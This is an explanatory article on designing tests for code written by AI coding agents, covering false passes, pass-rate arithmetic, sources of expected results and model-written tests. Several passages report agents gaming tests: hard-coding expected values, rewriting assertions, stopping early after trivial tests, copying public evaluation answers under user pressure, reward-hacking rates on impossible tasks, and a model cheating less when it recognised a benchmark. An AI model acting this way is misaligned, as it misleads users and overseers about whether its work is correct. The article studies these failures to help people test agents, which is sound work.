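# Designing tests for code written by AI agents

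## How a coding agent works against a test suite

A software test is a short program that runs another program on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers gather tests into a suite and run it after each change to check that the change works and hasn't broken anything else. Until recently, a person wrote the program being tested, and the suite was one of several checks on their work. Now the programmer may be a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it judges the task done, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The agent runs the tests as it works, reads the failures, and usually stops once the tests pass, so the choice of tests partly determines which program it writes.

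The intent behind a task is everything the person who sets it wants the software to do, including what nobody wrote down. The specification is the written part of that intent, meaning the prompt, any documents, and perhaps an existing program to imitate. Tests usually cover only some of the specification.

### One session, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent for a function, `split(total, n)`, that divides a restaurant bill in whole cents among n people. The shares must add up to the bill. No two shares may differ by more than one cent, and the larger ones come first. The function must refuse invalid input, such as a bill for zero people. A bill of 100 cents for three people should therefore give [34, 33, 33]. The project already contains two tests:

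```python
def test_two_people():
    assert split(100, 2) == [50, 50]

def test_three_people():
    assert split(90, 3) == [30, 30, 30]
```

The agent reads the request and the test file, then writes a first version that returns `total // n`, the bill divided by the number of people with any remainder dropped. It runs the suite. Both tests fail, and the output shows that the function returned the single number 50 where the first test expected the list [50, 50]. The agent edits the function so that it repeats the number n times, runs the suite again and gets two passes. It then writes a short message to the user: the function is ready. At no point has anyone tried a bill that does not divide evenly. (A current agent would almost certainly get a function this small right. Its merit as an example is that the fault is visible at a glance.)

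*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic loop behind OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model the user's request. The model replies with either a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command, or a closing message. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message, and nothing in the basic loop checks whether that message is true.

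*Knowledge as Code* (2026) notes in its definition of a coding agent that the agent reads the output of each action before choosing the next. The agent therefore uses whatever a failing test prints to choose its next edit. Agents also tend to run tests early. In the sample session for "fix the failing tests" in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent runs the suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the suite again. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examined recorded agent runs at the point where the transcript reached 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Of the runs still active, 87.5% had executed a test command and 32.8% had made a detectable edit, so more than half had run tests before making a detectable edit.

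Tests affect the end of a session even more than the beginning. "Claude stops when the work looks done," according to Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of Claude Code. If the agent has a check it can run, it works, runs the check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. Otherwise, the user has to notice every mistake. Users can also add a script that blocks the agent from ending its turn while the check fails, though Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes another option, in which a second model compares the work with the user's stated goal each time the agent tries to stop. The article recommends goals such as a number of passing tests, because the agent then doesn't have to decide what is good enough.

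This is sensible advice. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a course for engineers, contrasts this feedback loop with the older pattern, in which engineers learn whether code works minutes later from an automated build, days later from a tester or weeks later from production. An early signal saves a lot of human checking if it is reliable. The course therefore also has engineers tell the agent to fix the code rather than the test when a test fails.

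*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on large tasks, a pass on tests the agent chose itself was very weak evidence that its code worked. The study gave ten agents 73 tasks, each of which extended one software feature over two to ten stages. The agents could run any tests they liked, but never saw the results of the held-out tests that the researchers ran after each stage. The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, only 52.7% passed the held-out tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task, those whose last run passed did better by only five percentage points. The reference solutions changed a median of 426 source lines per stage, and many failures came from errors that the agent had left in its own earlier code. A pass is probably stronger evidence on small,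 self-contained jobs.

### The vocabulary of tests

An *assertion* is a line in a test that must hold for the test to pass, such as `assert split(100, 2) == [50, 50]`. Every assertion relies on an *oracle*, which is whatever the test uses to decide whether an output is right. Here the oracle is the value `[50, 50]`. An oracle can also be a rule ("the shares add up to the total"), a trusted older program, or a human judge.

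Tests also differ in how much of the software they run. A *unit test* runs one small piece by itself. Engineers at Google use the term for tests of code such as a single class or method, so both tests of `split` are unit tests. An *integration test* runs several parts together. For example, it might save a bill in a database, have the application load and split it, and check the shares that the application stores. An *end-to-end test* runs the whole application much as a customer would, for example by opening the page in a browser, entering a bill for three people and reading the amounts on the screen.

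Some parts are slow, expensive or unpredictable to run in a test. Programmers often replace such a part with a *mock*, a stand-in with fixed replies, such as a fake card service that approves every payment. The test then no longer covers the real part. In an example from web.dev's *Types of automated testing*, a mocked query that always returns the same two entries cannot show that the software can connect to a database, whereas a query to a real test database can. End-to-end tests typically use fewer stand-ins and several real dependencies, according to Google's *Larger Testing*. None of these names has a rigorous definition, as web.dev also warns, and teams draw the line between unit and integration tests in different places.

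A *regression test* checks that working behaviour, often behaviour that was once broken, still works. If a customer complains that three shares of a 100-cent bill came to 99 cents, the programmer fixes the bug, adds `assert split(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]` and keeps that test permanently. Such tests accumulate as bugs are fixed. The engineer Dan Luu recalls in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that the chip company Centaur generally kept every test that had found a bug, until its regression suite took three months to run on its machines. Most software teams keep a smaller suite and use *continuous integration* (CI), a service that automatically runs the tests on each proposed change. If an edit to the tip calculator breaks `split`, CI reports the failure before anyone accepts the edit.

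*Line coverage* is the percentage of a program's lines that the tests execute, so tests that run eight lines out of ten give 80% coverage. Low coverage is a strong sign that a file needs more testing, but Chromium's *Writing Tests in C++*, a guide for developers of the open-source browser, cautions that high coverage does not show that a file is well tested. For example, the faulty `split` from the session above has a one-line body that both tests execute, so its coverage is 100% even though it still loses a cent. Mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many make a test fail, comes closer to measuring what a suite can catch.

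### What changes when the author is a model

A programmer who writes `split` for an employer usually knows what it is for, and knows that money missing from a bill will lead to complaints, whether or not a test covers it. A model can often fill gaps in a request correctly from its general knowledge of bills, but it can't tell from that knowledge whether the larger shares should come first, or what the restaurant's accountant asked for last spring. Anthropic tells users that Claude "can infer intent, but it can't read your mind." Where the specification leaves something out, the tests may be the most exact statement of the task that the agent has. They also guide its style. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds that agents pick up a project's existing testing patterns without extra prompting.

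Human reviewers used to catch some of what the tests missed. A colleague who read the one-line `split` might well have asked where the remainder went. Human review has become less common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management aimed to double output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) carried the company's label for AI authorship, and the number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI grew from 19% to 84%.

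The company may have found that it could read less without harm. He and colleagues saw no rise in follow-up fixes or in the share of changes that developers later reversed. These measures are coarse, though, and a silent error of one cent per bill might not show up in either. The decline in reading also extends beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI projects on GitHub and found fewer human comments per thousand changed lines for every type of pull request, including those without any trace of AI.

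Luu writes that one person with agents can produce more code than ten people could review, and he is comfortable shipping code that no human has reviewed. His confidence comes from Centaur, which did no code review by default and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. But Centaur employed about as many test engineers as designers, and kept roughly a thousand machines busy generating and running tests. Few teams that use coding agents have anything comparable. Luu warns that when a project takes in hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything that isn't constrained from degrading "will rapidly degrade."

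An ordinary test suite is written on the assumption that a knowledgeable author and a careful reviewer will handle what it leaves out. A coding agent now uses the suite both as instructions and to determine when it may stop. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) distinguishes the programs that satisfy the specification from those that pass the visible tests, the ones whose results the agent can use while it works. The second set is far larger because those tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs. If the agent stops when the visible tests pass, it can stop at any program in that set. The software can still be good. In the paper's experiment, a strong agent with precise specifications wrote three small services five times each, and all 15 programs also passed the held-out tests, although the visible tests did not require that.

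### Two wrong programs that pass

For the bill splitter, it is easy to write down members of the larger set. Here is the program from the session:

```python
def split(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

And here is another, which does no arithmetic at all:

```python
def split(total, n):
    answers = {(100, 2): [50, 50],
               (90, 3): [30, 30, 30]}
    return answers[(total, n)]
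```

Both pass both tests. On other inputs they part ways with the specification, and with each other:

| Call | Right result | Repeats `total // n` | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| `split(100, 2)` | [50, 50] | [50, 50] | [50, 50] |
| `split(90, 3)` | [30, 30, 30] | [30, 30, 30] | [30, 30, 30] |
| `split(100, 3)` | [34, 33, 33] | [33, 33, 33] | error |
| `split(100, -2)` | refusal | empty list | error |

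The first program drops the remainder of the division, which can be up to n − 1 cents when n people split the bill. It looks like a solution, and a person could have written it by mistake. It passes both tests because 100 divides evenly by two and 90 by three. It also accepts a bill for minus two people and returns an empty list.

The second program makes sense only as an answer to the two tests. It raises an error on every other bill, so it correctly refuses invalid input only by accident. Each program is a false pass, a wrong program that the suite accepts, and the agent would see the same two passes after writing a correct one. Adding the test `split(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]` would expose both. An agent could then repair the first program by handing out the leftover cents, and the second by adding a row to the table.

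## Why a program can pass its tests and still be wrong

A test suite that accepts some wrong programs can still be worth running. The value of a pass depends equally on how often wrong programs pass the tests and how often the agent writes correct programs. People tend to overlook the second factor because a pass looks the same whether the agent is usually right or usually wrong.

### The arithmetic of a pass

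Suppose an agent makes one attempt at a task, and the attempt is correct with probability p. Assume that correct programs always pass the suite and that wrong ones pass with probability f, the false-pass rate. Of all attempts, a share p are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The chance that a passing program is correct is therefore:

P(correct given pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

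A suite that catches nine out of ten wrong programs has f = 0.1. On an easy task, where p = 0.6, a program that passes is correct with probability 0.6 / 0.64, or 94%. On a hard task, where p = 0.05, that probability is 0.05 / 0.145, or 34%. The suite is equally strict on both tasks, but a program that passes on the hard one is more likely to be wrong than right. Similarly, when doctors screen for a rare disease, most positive results can come from healthy people even if the test is good.

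A pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 1/f, which is ten here. Odds of 3 to 2 become 15 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 become only about 1 to 2. Hard tasks therefore need stricter test suites. If f were 0.01, a program that passed on the hard task would be correct 84% of the time.

Retries make things worse. Consider 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, with the same suite as before:

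| Tasks | Programs that pass | Correct among them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one attempt | 640 | 600 | 94% |
| Hard, one attempt | 145 | 50 | 34% |
| All, one attempt | 785 | 650 | 83% |
| All, retried until they pass | 2,000 | 1,282 | 64% |

When the agent gets one attempt per task, most of its programs for hard tasks fail the suite, so the programs that pass are mainly for easy tasks. If the agent retries every task until it passes, it also ends up with a passing program for each hard task, and about two thirds of those programs are wrong. A program that took more attempts to pass is more likely to be for a hard task, and so more likely to be wrong. In this mixture of easy and hard tasks, a program that passes on the first attempt is right 83% of the time, one that passes on the second 73%, and one that passes on the fourth 49%.

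These figures assume that attempts are independent, meaning that each retry is a fresh program with the same p and f as the last. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied such retries by having language models write many solutions to short Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to find which of those were wrong. Retries cannot lower f, so they cannot raise accuracy above a certain ceiling, however many are run. The share of false passes also rose with the number of attempts, because the tasks still unsolved were mostly hard ones.

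Their appendix fits a similar model of easy and hard tasks to results from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Llama solved 87% of easy problems and 13% of hard ones, 58% of the problems were easy, and a quarter of wrong programs passed the tests. With those values, a passing program is correct 84% of the time after one attempt and 72% of the time if the language model retries until it passes. Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the harm of false passes against the benefit of correct programs. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four language models they compared, even if the attempts themselves were free. These numbers are out of date, since all the language models date from 2024 or earlier and the problems are tiny. But the ceiling on accuracy follows from the arithmetic and applies to any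 language model that retries in this way.

### What changes when the agent reads the failures

After a failure, a coding agent usually reads the output and edits the program it already has, so its attempts are not independent. This can raise p, because the output often points to a real mistake. It can also raise f, because an agent that has seen the expected results can make a wrong program match them, which a fresh wrong program would do only by luck. For `split`, the bill-splitting function from the previous section, a message that the test expected [34, 33, 33] gives the agent everything it needs to add another row to the lookup table.

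Both effects can be large at once. Suppose feedback raises p on the hard task from 0.05 to 0.15 and f from 0.1 to 0.5. The agent now solves three times as many hard tasks, but a program that passes is correct only 26% of the time, down from 34%. In the extreme case, where the agent edits every wrong program until it passes, f reaches 1 and the formula gives p, so a pass adds nothing to what the user could have guessed about the task beforehand.

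Correct programs can also fail tests, contrary to the earlier assumption. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from real projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, rather than to accept every valid solution. If correct programs pass only with probability c, cp replaces p in both places in the formula, and a pass is slightly weaker evidence that a program is correct. A later section covers what agents do when a test rejects correct work.

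### Four causes of a false pass

The formula treats all wrong programs alike, but they pass a suite for different reasons. One reason is that the agent deliberately games the tests. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, by Fu, lists the textbook methods: rewriting an assertion so that it always holds, hard-coding the expected values (as in the lookup table for `split`), and exiting the program early. Fu, who trains and evaluates coding agents, considers these methods relatively easy to catch if another agent monitors the session.

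An agent can also fit its program to the examples without any intention to cheat. Suppose that the suite now includes `split(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]`, and the agent repairs its first program like this:

```python
def split(total, n):
    shares = [total // n] * n
    shares[0] += total % n
    return shares
```

This version passes all three tests and no longer loses any money. But it gives all the leftover cents to the first person, so `split(101, 3)` returns [35, 33, 33] instead of [34, 34, 33]. The tests don't catch this because the remainder is always zero or one, and in those cases the wrong rule still gives the right answer. Stroebl and colleagues found similar errors when they read ten false passes chosen at random. In one, a function that should pick the positive numbers out of a list also turned fractions into whole numbers, which the original tests didn't catch because they contained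 only whole numbers.

An agent can also stop early, which breaks no rule, so a monitor that looks for cheating won't flag it. While training agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the task done as soon as those passed. Fu borrows an extreme example from Google DeepMind's work on a training method called MONA. The agent first writes a test that checks that an empty input list gives an empty output list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list.

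The *FeatureArc* results from the previous section suggest how weak such self-chosen checks can be. The pass rates in that study imply that the agents' own tests passed about 77% of the time when the work was correct and about 70% of the time when it was wrong. An f of 0.7 is very high and close to the pass rate for correct work, so the test result hardly helps to distinguish correct work from wrong work.

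The last cause is honest misunderstanding, where an agent works carefully on the wrong task. For instance, it might assume that the restaurant writes off the odd cents, and then test that rule thoroughly. Misunderstanding is more likely when nobody has put the requirements in one place. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that tested 11 models in a simulated software company. Each of its 101 assignments came with 26 simulated colleagues, who held scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change does its job, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Some gap is to be expected, since one missed requirement leaves an assignment incomplete, but a gap this wide suggests that the agents often got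 assignments only partly right.

The same code can have several of these causes. The one-line `split` that drops the remainder could come from an agent that fitted the two examples, one that stopped early, or one that misread the request. The right response depends on which it was:

- Against gaming, it helps to forbid the shortcut and to stop the agent from editing the tests or reading the answers.
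- A ban does little about fitting, because the agent isn't knowingly breaking a rule. Held-out tests on other inputs expose it.
- Early stopping calls for a finish line that the agent didn't choose. Fu reports large improvements from crudely forcing the agent to keep going, and from better training examples.
- More tests cure a misunderstanding only if they come from someone who understands the task. If the agent writes them, it will probably repeat its mistake in the expected results. A clearer specification or a question to the user does more.

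### A study of pressure to raise a score

Users who don't read the code often track progress by a single number, such as the count of passing tests. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a user keeps demanding a higher score. The tasks came from machine learning, where a program learns from examples to make predictions for new cases. Each task had training data, a public evaluation set and a private one. The agent could open a file containing the correct answers for the public set, but the private set was hidden. The researchers called a run exploitative if the agent at any point used the public answers as a shortcut to a better public score.

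In a small trial on census data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were each run five times. After each round, the user reported the public score and asked for another improvement. In all ten runs, the model began exploiting the public score within ten rounds and reached 100% on it, while accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first did this after 1.4 rounds on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 after 3.6.

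The main study used 34 tasks adapted from competitions on the data-science site Kaggle: 10 with tables, 12 with text and 12 with images. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds. A language model, GPT-5.4, judged which rounds were exploitative. It agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of a sample. Most of its errors were exploitative rounds it missed, so the results probably undercount them.

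Of the 1,326 runs, 403 (about 30%) were exploitative. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, which doesn't fit the rates it reports for each family of models.) Exploitative runs occurred in all 34 tasks and with all 13 agents except Llama 3.3 70B. In about half of the exploitative rounds the agent copied the public answers into its output, and in nearly half it trained its program on them. OpenAI's models exploited the answers in 61% of runs, mostly by copying them, and GPT-5.4 did so in 97%. Anthropic's models did so in 27%, mostly by training on them.

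Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger agents exploit more. They ranked the agents by their best private scores and compared that ranking with how often each was exploitative. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched perfectly, was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. Both are statistically significant, but they are based on only 13 models from four families. The Llama models and DeepSeek R1 almost never exploited, so much of the correlation could reflect differences between families rather than strength.

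Stroebl and colleagues, on the other hand, found that weaker models produce more false passes. The two results are compatible because they concern different causes of false passes. The weaker models in the 2024 experiments wrote buggy programs that passed tests that checked too little. Such errors become rarer as p rises, but stronger models are better at gaming the tests when a shortcut is available. If so, gaming should account for a growing share of false passes as models improve, even if the total falls.

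Two smaller experiments tested what drives the behaviour, using four agents on three tasks, or 12 runs per setting. The first varied the user's tone from friendly to abusive. By the fifth round, 25% of runs were exploitative under mild encouragement and 75% under high pressure ("This still is not enough!!!"). High pressure also led to much worse results on the private set. The main study used high pressure by default, so its 30% figure applies to a demanding user. Oddly, the early rate was lower under abuse, at 42%, but with so few runs the difference may be chance.

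The second experiment changed the instructions. All 12 runs were exploitative with the default prompt, 9 were when the prompt described the public answers as part of a held-out test set, and only one was when it explicitly forbade using them for training, tuning or direct prediction. The "held-out test set" wording left room for interpretation. In one run with that wording, on a task about locating characters in old Japanese texts, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the instruction, decided not to train on the answers, and then copied them into its submission. The submission got a perfect public score and a private score of 0.01 out of 1.

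The prohibition worked so well that some of these runs may not have been gaming in any strong sense. The user had asked for a higher public score, and the default prompt didn't say the answers were off limits. Gaming unit tests in a code project also usually takes more work than copying a column of evaluation answers from a data file. The study is good evidence that agents will raise a score at the expense of its purpose when the user asks only for a higher score, but its 30% figure doesn't estimate how often they game ordinary tests.

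### Rates for newer models

Developers report some rates of test gaming in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. A common method is to set coding problems with no honest solution, so any pass must come from a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 37.5% on such problems, or 20% when the prompt told the model not to hack. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45% of the time without that instruction and 37.5% with it. The instruction helped much less here than in the public-score study, perhaps because an agent with an impossible task has no honest option except to report failure.

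*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a lower rate in more recent outside tests, using an unfinished benchmark of tasks with a planted shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, with nearly all the cheating in two environments. Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, cheated in about 30%. Like the fall from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, these results count against the idea that stronger models must cheat more.

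In one environment, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but this fell to 7% after the author added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited an unintended flaw in an ordinary benchmark task. Its low average may therefore come partly from recognising planted shortcuts, in which case the average would understate how often it takes shortcuts in real projects. The author calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

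In the formula, f is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, whatever the cause. These percentages can't be used as f because they measure the share of runs with a hack, on tasks chosen to elicit hacks. A team that wants to know f for its own suite has to measure it, for example by planting faults and counting how many the tests miss.

### Whether people could use the passing code

Another way to judge a pass is to ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept the code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, all but 31 of which had passed the tests. The patches addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests, with tests based on the original human fixes.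 The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

To account for how strict maintainers can be, METR also gave them human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of those. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other parts of the code, and failure to fix the reported problem. The tests were wrong less often when they failed a patch. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one.

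A rejected patch can still be a correct program, since many of the rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. These are part of the intent, but hardly any test suite covers them. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors normally can. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the proportion rejected is probably different now. Within the study, newer models had mostly progressed from failing the tests to passing them but failing on code quality, and then to being accepted.

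In a smaller but more detailed study from August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects and ran the original developers' tests, which the agent never saw, on its code. The code passed 38% of the time. METR's researchers, rather than the projects' maintainers, then reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of those was a clear false pass because it lacked part of the core functionality, and all four had too few tests of their own. The researchers estimated that a passing patch needed 26 more minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task, so even these patches saved a good deal of labour.

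### What happens after the code is accepted

If false passes were common and harmful, they should lead to more fixes and reversals later. The evidence is mixed. At the company they studied, He and colleagues found no rise in either, although the number of pull requests doubled. One possible explanation is that much of a company's work is routine, so most programs are right before they are tested. When that share, p, is 0.9, about 99% of the programs that pass are right, even if the suite lets through one wrong program in ten.

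Developers may also be testing more. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after the projects adopted agents, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. All three measures of testing improved somewhat in the projects with agents. Reviews became quicker and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes that change to wider trends.

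In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) tracked 6,774 pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people, all accepted into the same popular open-source projects over the same period. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests as for people's. In about 70% of cases, the agent that wrote the code also wrote the fix, which reduces the work left for people.

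These results need not conflict. The study by He and colleagues compared one company with its own past. A company can keep its rate of fixes steady as agents write more of its code if its tests, automated review or choice of tasks improve. Barnett compared agents with people directly and found a difference that such improvements would hide in a comparison over time.

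## Where expected results come from, and what happens when the agent writes the tests

A test can try exactly the input that exposes a fault and still accept the faulty program, if its expected result is wrong. Suppose someone asks the agent for more tests of its one-line `split`, the version that drops the leftover cents. The agent calls the function on a bill of 100 cents for three people, sees [33, 33, 33], and writes:

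```python
def test_uneven_bill():
    assert split(100, 3) == [33, 33, 33]
```

The test was bound to pass, because its expected value is a copy of the output. In the formula from the previous section, such a test has a false-pass rate f of 1, so a pass is no evidence that the program is correct. The test can still detect later changes to the output, but the first change it detects will probably be the fix to `split`. The test will then fail and make the correct version look broken.

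*Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken* (Zilberfeld, 2026) gives a similar example. A function for checking credit cards treated a card as expired from the second day of its expiry month, although cards stay valid until the month ends. Zilberfeld, who trains software testers, had a model write tests for the function, and one test asserted that a card expiring in September 2026 had already expired on 16 September. The model had the code but no statement of the rule, so it based the expected result on the code.

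### Sources of an expected result

An expected result therefore has to come from somewhere other than the code under test. The most obvious source is the specification. Someone reads the rules for `split`, works out [34, 33, 33] on paper and types it in. Each answer takes effort, so there are usually few of them, and they cover only the cases their author thought of. The author may also assume a requirement that isn't in the specification. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for a bug in the web server Caddy. The test required an error whenever a certain setting was empty. The bug report didn't include this requirement, and the test rejected a correct fix.

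*Differential testing* runs the same inputs through the new program and an existing reference program, and counts any disagreement as a failure. Nobody has to know the right answers beforehand, so testing a thousand inputs takes little more human effort than testing ten. The method suits rewrites and replacements. When Claude wrote a C compiler, for example, the existing compiler GCC served as the reference. Where the reference is wrong, though, the new program must copy the mistake to pass. Most new features have no reference. An agent can write a second version of its own program to compare with, but it may well make the same mistake in both.

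For public standards, someone has often already worked out the expected results and published them as a *conformance suite*. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) cites JustHTML, a web page parser that its developer built with coding agents and that passes the 9,200 tests of a public suite. Such a suite is probably the best source of expected results for the standard it covers. However, it doesn't cover behavior specific to one product, and an agent that can read the tests can fit its program to them.

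A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a program's whole output, such as a rendered page or a log, which the test compares with each later output. Like a single expected value copied from the program's output, a snapshot is only as good as the check someone made before saving it. An unchecked snapshot records whatever the program did, including any mistakes.

Some outputs have no single right value. A language model can judge whether a game screen looks right, for example, and may be the only practical judge, but its verdicts are less dependable than a comparison of two values. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) gave four models Java code and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion was right. In some settings the models were correct less than half the time, and they were better at writing assertions than at judging them. The models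 included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so current ones presumably do much better. But a judge that misreads the task in the same way as the agent will still accept the agent's mistake.

### How a round trip hides a shared error

Tests of compression code seem to need no separately prepared expected results. A test compresses some data, decompresses the result and checks that the output matches the original. Any input will do, since each input is its own expected result. The same *round trip* works for saving and loading a file, or encoding and decoding a message.

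Suppose the restaurant sends each bill to its bank as four bytes, and the bank's specification puts the most significant byte first. The agent gets the order backwards in both functions:

```python
def encode(cents):
    return cents.to_bytes(4, "little")

def decode(data):
    return int.from_bytes(data, "little")

def test_round_trip():
    assert decode(encode(100)) == 100
```

The test passes, as it would for any amount that fits into four bytes, because the second mistake undoes the first. The bank, which reads the bytes in the right order, receives a bill for 1,677,721,600 cents, or almost 17 million dollars. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also pass every round-trip test. Checking one value from the specification, that `encode(100)` equals `bytes([0, 0, 0, 100])`, exposes the byte-order mistake.

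Claude Sonnet 5, working in Claude Code, wrote every line of TinyMonOS, a small operating system from July 2026, including the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. At one point the assembler dropped the constant from a certain multiplication instruction, so compiled programs looked for array elements in the wrong places in memory. A test of arrays still passed, because the program wrote each element to the wrong place and then read it back from there. The fault came to light only when a compiled program tried to read its command-line arguments, an array that the Linux kernel had written, and couldn't open its input file.

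Monperrus counted 113 faults in the system over the whole session, 45 of which produced no error message. For example, the compiler read the code for a backspace as the letter b, so a user who typed `build` saw `uild`. A test that waits for a crash misses such faults. A test that compares the screen with the expected text catches them. Another 12 faults were in the tests and test scripts themselves, and some of these made a check report success after a step had failed. The paper draws five guidelines from this experience:

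1. Combine several kinds of oracle. TinyMonOS used stated outputs, comparison with older tools, and a *fixed point*, in which the compiler compiles its own source code and the resulting compiler must then produce an identical copy of itself.
2. Have the agent write and run tests of the whole system, since its unit tests cover only what it thought of.
3. Derive verdicts so that a failed step can't end in a success message, and count a missing verdict as a failure. One test in the project had no registered expected result, so the test runner silently skipped it.
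4. Try each check on a system that is known to work. One script waited for a start-up message that the machine had already printed before the script connected.
5. Keep the test scripts from interfering with themselves. A clean-up command that stops every process with a matching name can also stop the test.

A fixed-point test has the same weakness as a round-trip test, which is a good reason to combine it with other checks. A compiler can reproduce itself perfectly and still mistranslate something that only other programs use. In TinyMonOS, a test that started the operating system and typed commands into it covered that gap. The guidelines come from one session with one model, so they are advice supported by good examples. Nobody has compared projects that follow them with projects that don't.

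### How often model-written tests enforce a fault

In their 2024 study, Konstantinou and colleagues also had the models write assertions, and found that these mostly captured what the code did and not what it was meant to do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, October 2026) reports a much larger measurement. The researchers took 145 past pull requests from three scientific Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults in the code that the pull requests had changed. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could catch. For each faulty version, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote a test without seeing the correct version. The researchers then ran the test on both versions.

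Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. The researchers call these tests fault-enforcing. Only 2% to 5% did the opposite and revealed the fault. The rest gave the same result on both versions.

This outcome is partly a result of the method, because the model had up to six rounds to revise each test to make it pass on the code it had been given. But test-generating tools commonly work this way, and so does an agent that keeps editing until every test passes. Such tools also discard tests that still fail at the end, which would include every test that revealed a fault. Of the tests that passed on the faulty code, which are the ones a tool could keep, 11% were fault-enforcing in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas.

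Tests that enforce a fault also tend to last. When Charoosaei and colleagues replayed each project's later history, 83% to 91% of these tests were still enforcing their fault at the end. The developers' own tests later caught the fault in only 6% to 36% of cases. A reviewer might spot fault-enforcing tests by looking for ones that expect the program to raise an error. Between 37% and 57% of them did, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed a fault. In a SciPy example, the fault made an ordinary call fail, and the test asserted that it should fail.

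Tests catch more faults when the test writer hasn't seen the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected wrong programs that five models had written for short Python tasks, then asked the same models for tests. Tests written in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description caught about 25% of the faults. Tests written in the conversation where the model had produced the wrong program caught about 14%. Showing a model both the description and the code was hardly better than showing it the code alone. Prompts that told the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests did not close the gap.

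When the tests written from the description alone triggered the fault, they were more likely than the others to expect the right result. They were no better at triggering it, and often did so less frequently, though all the methods executed nearly every line of code. Their advantage therefore seems to come from their expected values, as one would predict if the code had been misleading the model.

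At 25%, three out of four faults still went undetected. The programs were short functions with faults chosen to be hard to find, and none of the five models was a leading one. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that generated suites caught at most about 30% of faults, even with a written specification and inputs that triggered the faults.

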